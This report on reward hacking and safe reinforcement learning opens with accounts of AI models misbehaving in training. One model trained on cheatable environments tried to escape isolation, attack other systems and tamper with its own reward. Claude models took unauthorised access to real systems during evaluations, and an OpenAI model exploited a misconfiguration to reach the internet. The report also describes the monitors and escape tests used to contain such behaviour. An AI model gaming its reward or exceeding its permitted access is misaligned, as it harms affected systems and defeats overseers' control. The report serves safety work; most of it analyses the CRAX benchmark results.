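A later experiment by Anthropic suggests what can happen if such problems stay in training. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its isolated environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of the company's public models. The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to harmful actions, but not how often it does, because the faulty environments were far more concentrated than in a normal run.

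In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned them to use only after repairing them. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the pauses were meant to allow time for real-time monitoring and stronger isolation. Anthropic's monitor for evaluations blocks a suspicious action before it runs and ends the task, much like a safety filter combined with early termination. The company modified the monitor for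 training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### How much computation was lost

Anthropic says that it discarded three days of training, but not how much computation they used or how long the whole run was. Three days would be 10% of a 30-day run but 3% of a 100-day run. *Let It Flow* reports that generating episodes often takes about 70% of the total time in this kind of training, so it probably accounted for most of the loss. ROME's training system discards episodes from policies that are too many versions old, for the same reason that on-policy methods discard old batches. After a rollback, episodes from the abandoned policy would also be a poor guide to the restored one, though they could still help developers find faulty tasks and train monitors.

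OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, and says that its largest planned run was still on hold in August. It mentions great cost and delays but gives no total. Unlike a rollback, a pause does not undo any learning, and the idle hardware can do other work.

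OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new safeguards, including offline training environments that the company tested by having its strongest models try to escape.

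Prevention also uses computation throughout training. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity it checks. If that activity made up 70% of a training run's computation, monitoring all of it would add 14% to the total. That is less computation than a rollback would waste if it discarded a fifth of the run, but more than if it discarded a twentieth. Computation is not the only concern, because restoring a checkpoint cannot undo the harm done when an agent breaks into another company's systems.

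No laboratory appears to have published a measurement of the training computation it lost to unsafe behaviour. Such a measurement would need to include the computation used for discarded updates and the further training needed to regain the same performance. The only published dollar estimate is for the computation OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which experts told Fortune probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

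## What CRAX shows about learning speed and violations

Few of the studies described so far measured learning speed and violations during training in the same runs, and many trained each method only five times. Tomilin and colleagues measured both in CRAX, the benchmark they released in June 2026, and also tested how much the results vary by chance. P3O had the most violations in CRAX, which conflicts with the C-TRPO study, where it had the lowest average cost regret.

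### Eight tasks and eight algorithms

In three tasks, which resemble the robot among hazards, a ball-shaped robot has to reach goals, push a block to a goal, or circle a fixed point without crossing a boundary. In the four walking tasks, a humanoid has to stay under a speed limit or a low ceiling, a two-legged walker has to avoid stepping in hazards, and a six-legged robot has to keep certain feet off the ground. In the last task, a robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding hazards. Each task has three levels. In the goal task, for example, the robot faces 12 hazards at Level 1 and 20 at Level 3, eight of which are solid.

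Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps per task and level, with ten independent runs that used different random seeds. The cost limit was 25 per episode, and "safe" here means the final policy's average cost was below that limit.

CRAX tests ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, and seven safe methods. Five were described earlier: plain PPO-Lagrangian, Stooke and colleagues' variant (PPO-PID), the *Saute RL* method (PPO-Sauté), the switching method CRPO, and P3O, whose penalty is κ × max(0, predicted excess cost). PPOCost subtracts each step's cost from its reward with a fixed weight of 1. FOCOPS calculates the best new action probabilities that stay within a trust region and the cost limit, then adjusts the network to match them.

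### Scoring a training run

Let R(t) and C(t) be the average reward and cost per episode after t steps, T the length of training and b the cost limit. R* is the highest final reward that any of the compared safe methods reached on the task. The two training measures are

reward efficiency = (1 / (R* T)) ∫ R(t) dt
cumulative violation = (1 / (b T)) ∫ max(0, C(t) − b) dt.

Reward efficiency is the average reward during training as a fraction of R*. Cumulative violation is the average excess cost as a fraction of the limit. Take two made-up runs with b = 25 and R* = 40:

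| Fifth of training | Run A: reward / cost | Run B: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 / 50 | 20 / 75 |
| Second | 15 / 40 | 30 / 50 |
| Third | 25 / 25 | 30 / 35 |
| Fourth | 30 / 20 | 30 / 25 |
| Fifth | 30 / 25 | 30 / 25 |

Run A has an average reward of 21 and an average excess of 8, so its reward efficiency is 21/40 = 0.525 and its cumulative violation is 8/25 = 0.32. Run B's averages are 28 and 17, so its reward efficiency is 0.70 and its cumulative violation is 0.68. Both runs end with the same policy, but run B learns faster and violates the limit more.

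Reward efficiency counts in full any reward the robot earned while breaking the limit. If only the stages within the limit counted, run A would score 0.425 and run B 0.30, reversing the ranking. A high reward efficiency therefore doesn't mean a method quickly found a good safe policy.

Cumulative violation can also be the same for short, severe violations and long, mild ones. A cost of 50 for a tenth of training and a cost of 27.5 throughout both give a cumulative violation of 0.1. Belouadah and colleagues separate these cases by measuring the share of batches above the limit after the first 30% of training.

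### Final results for all the methods

The table combines the three levels, which makes 24 cases. The second column counts the cases in which a method earned the highest reward of any safe policy. The last two columns give reward and cost on two of the hardest tasks.

| Method | Best safe reward | Share of cases safe | Goal, Level 3 | Walker among hazards, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 25.7 / 192.7 | 11,025 / 36.7 |
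| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 14.8 / 87.5 | 4,303 / 8.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 7.0 / 18.8 | 2,076 / 14.8 |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 8.6 / 26.0 | 1,148 / 10.4 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% | 52.7 / 191.0 | 9,304 / 35.1 |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 56.0 / 23.5 | 2,098 / 13.3 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 63.6 / 26.6 | 769 / 6.3 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 12.1 / 25.9 | 628 / 7.3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of the 24 cases but often earned little reward, especially at the higher levels. P3O and FOCOPS did best overall, though FOCOPS did well mainly on the navigation and arm tasks and barely learned to walk.

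P3O won the hardest six-legged task with a reward of 0.1, because no safe policy learned to walk there. PPO's two wins came in cases where the limit was so loose that a robot could ignore it and still be safe. The counts also depend on the strict cut-off, since four of CRPO's five failures at Level 3 had costs between 25.0 and 25.9. If costs up to 26 counted as safe, CRPO's overall share would rise from 58% to 79%.

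Some of the rankings also depend on tuning. PPO's clip range sets how far an action's probability can change before further change stops improving the training objective. On the first level of the block-pushing task, narrowing this range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip range, earned about 50 in the same test. Costs hardly changed. PPO-Lagrangian's low reward in the main comparison may therefore come partly from a setting unrelated to safety.

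Tuning probably also explains PPO-Sauté's poor safety, despite the very low costs in its original paper. The method is very sensitive to how it discounts the remaining safety budget. With a discount of 0.95, its costs were between 84 and 102 on the three tasks in the tuning test. With 0.999, they fell to 11 or less, but the reward was negative on the two navigation tasks.

### Speed and violations during training

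Tomilin and colleagues report the two training measures for four methods only at Level 1. P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. FOCOPS was the most efficient of the four on the goal, block-pushing and arm tasks.

P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the six tasks where any method exceeded the limit, with circling the exception. No method exceeded the limit at any point on the other two tasks, the low ceiling and the walker among hazards. On the humanoid's speed task, P3O's excess over the limit, averaged across training, was larger than the limit itself. Its final cost there was only 19.3, so a table of final results would not show these violations.

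PPO-PID violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either algorithm violated it. This agrees with Stooke and colleagues' results but not with those of *Saute RL*.

### When safe methods settle too early

On the hardest version of the walker task, PPO-Lagrangian earned about a fifth of PPO's reward and incurred only 14.8 of the 25 units of cost it was allowed. It could have found the best safe policy or converged prematurely.

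Tomilin and colleagues tested two other ways of training on Level 3 tasks without using more steps in total. A curriculum divided the steps equally between Levels 1, 2 and 3, and the robot kept its policy from one level to the next. With transfer, PPO spent half the steps training on Level 3 without a cost limit, and a safe method then continued training the same policy.

Both approaches improved results on the walker task. Agents that started from the unconstrained policy made better use of the cost budget than those trained directly, so better safe policies existed than the ones direct training found. This is clearer evidence of premature convergence than a low reward alone, because the total amount of data was the same.

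In CRAX, neither the curriculum nor transfer helped on the goal task. On the arm task, the curriculum improved every method except PPO-PID, but after transfer every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit. On the low-ceiling task, only the curriculum helped. Transfer also requires a long period of unsafe training.

### Why the two studies disagree about P3O

The two studies still disagree when their results are expressed in the same measure. Cumulative violation is the cost regret divided by the number of policies and by the limit. If Milosevic and colleagues used batches of 20,000 steps in their C-TRPO experiments, each run had 500 policies, and the average cumulative violation over the eight tasks would be 0.16 for P3O, 0.18 for PPO-PID, 0.36 for FOCOPS and 0.50 for PPO-Lagrangian. P3O was the safest of these four methods during training in that study and the least safe in CRAX.

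P3O's lead over C-TRPO depends on the averaging method. Milosevic and colleagues divide each regret by CPO's and leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. A plain sum over the eight tasks puts C-TRPO ahead, with a regret of about 14,400 against about 15,800 for P3O, because P3O did so badly on CarButton.

Differences between tasks probably explain part of the conflict. CRAX's navigation tasks have denser hazards, and P3O had trouble with CarButton in the earlier study. But the sharpest contrast is between two similar tasks. P3O had zero cost regret when Milosevic and colleagues trained a humanoid with a speed limit, whereas its largest reported overshoot in CRAX was on a humanoid speed task.

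Longer training should have made P3O look safer in CRAX. The first 10 million steps, the full length of the C-TRPO runs, count for only 2% of an average over 500 million steps. P3O must therefore have exceeded the limit by a very large amount or for a long time to produce a high cumulative violation.

The most likely explanation is that the two studies tested different versions of P3O. Zhang, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and fixed its penalty weight, κ, at 20 in their experiments. They prove that the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one if κ is at least as large as the ideal Lagrange multiplier, but a larger κ increases the worst-case error from using the old policy's data. Milosevic and colleagues also describe κ as preset. In CRAX, by contrast, κ starts at 0.01, grows by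 10% when cost is above the limit and shrinks by 10% when cost is below it.

At that rate, κ needs 80 increases to reach 20. If it changes once per update, and each update uses about 262,000 steps as the published settings imply, this takes 21 million steps, or about 4% of the run. On the humanoid's speed task, ordinary PPO ended with a cost of 1,153. A robot with that cost for 4% of training would have a cumulative violation of about 1.9 even if it were safe afterwards. The humanoid probably moves more slowly early in training, which would lower its cost, but a much smaller excess could explain P3O's result.

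This would also explain why PPO-Lagrangian was safer in CRAX, even though its penalty weight starts at zero. The weight grows in proportion to how far the cost exceeds the limit. With a cost of 1,153 in a 2,000-step episode, a single update would raise the weight to about 1.7, while P3O would need 54 updates to reach the same value.

The papers support this explanation only indirectly, because none compares the two versions on the same tasks. Milosevic and colleagues attribute P3O's low regret to its wide margin below the limit, which also reduced its reward. A strong penalty from the start could produce such a margin, but doesn't always. With κ fixed at 20, Zhang and colleagues' four-legged robot ended with a cost of 46 under a limit of 50, and P3O reached 24.4 under a limit of 25 in Belouadah and colleagues' Hopper test. Tomilin and colleagues tried starting κ at 0.1, but reported only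 the final reward and cost. Measuring cumulative violation in CRAX with κ fixed at 20 would test the explanation directly.

### How many runs a fair comparison needs

Five seeds per method is common in this field. Milosevic, Belouadah, Zhang and their colleagues all used five, as did *CAPSULE* (2026) and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). To test whether five is enough, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on every Level 1 task. For different numbers of seeds, they then calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance differences between runs.

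On average, the interval extended about 90% either side of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, then narrowed slowly as more seeds were added. With ten seeds, it extended about 5% either side on the goal and circling tasks, but still about 30% on three harder tasks, where an agent occasionally learns nothing useful.

A small sample can also look more precise than it is. On the block-pushing and arm tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

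If two methods each have an interval of 22%, the interval for the difference between them is about 31%. Five seeds are therefore enough to show that one method earns twice as much reward as another, but usually not that it earns 5% more. Narrowing each interval to 5% would take roughly 50 to 100 seeds on a typical CRAX task, while ten are enough on the easiest.

By this standard, some published improvements are too small to count as evidence. Belouadah and colleagues' CSPO scored 3,232 on the Ant task, 3% more than PPO-Lagrangian's 3,134, and the two confidence intervals overlap. Its lead on the Humanoid task was only 1%. CSPO's faster return to safety in PointGoal, in 3.1 batches instead of 7.1, is more convincing. C-TRPO's lead over P3O in PointGoal is far too large to be due to chance. CRAX's own results need the same caution, because the small difference in mean efficiency between PPO-Lagrangian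 and PPO-PID could easily be due to chance.

Running more seeds can't correct for differences between implementations. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on nearly identical Ant speed tasks in CRAX and Safety Gymnasium, with ten seeds each. Reward levelled off at about 3,000 in both, but this took about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety Gymnasium. The two implementations differed in how they simulated contact with the ground and in details of PPO. A method that appears to need half as many steps as one in another paper may therefore be no more efficient.

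### Where steps are cheap

CRAX simulates up to about a million steps per second on one graphics processor, 25 to 180 times as many as Safety Gymnasium on the tasks compared. At that speed, 500 million steps take under ten minutes, while a physical robot that acts 50 times a second would need about 116 days of continuous operation to take that many. The final rewards in CRAX therefore show what a method can achieve with almost unlimited data, and a method that does well there may still be impractical on a real machine.

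Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with an off-policy method, SAC with a Lagrangian penalty, on four Level 1 tasks. The SAC version met the safety limit on all four. It earned far more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on the low-ceiling task (4,988 compared with 2,719) and slightly more on the arm task, but less on the goal and Ant speed tasks, where it left most of its cost budget unused. This comparison also can't show which method needs less data, because both had 500 million steps, over a thousand times as many as CAL used on its Safety Gym tasks. SAC took more computing time in a test on the arm task without a safety limit, where a run took 41 minutes, compared with 13 for PPO.

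The benchmark also leaves out model-based methods such as SOOPER, ActSafe and SBSRL. Because Tomilin and colleagues tested only limits on average cost, their results don't show how much slower learning would be if every episode or step had to be safe.
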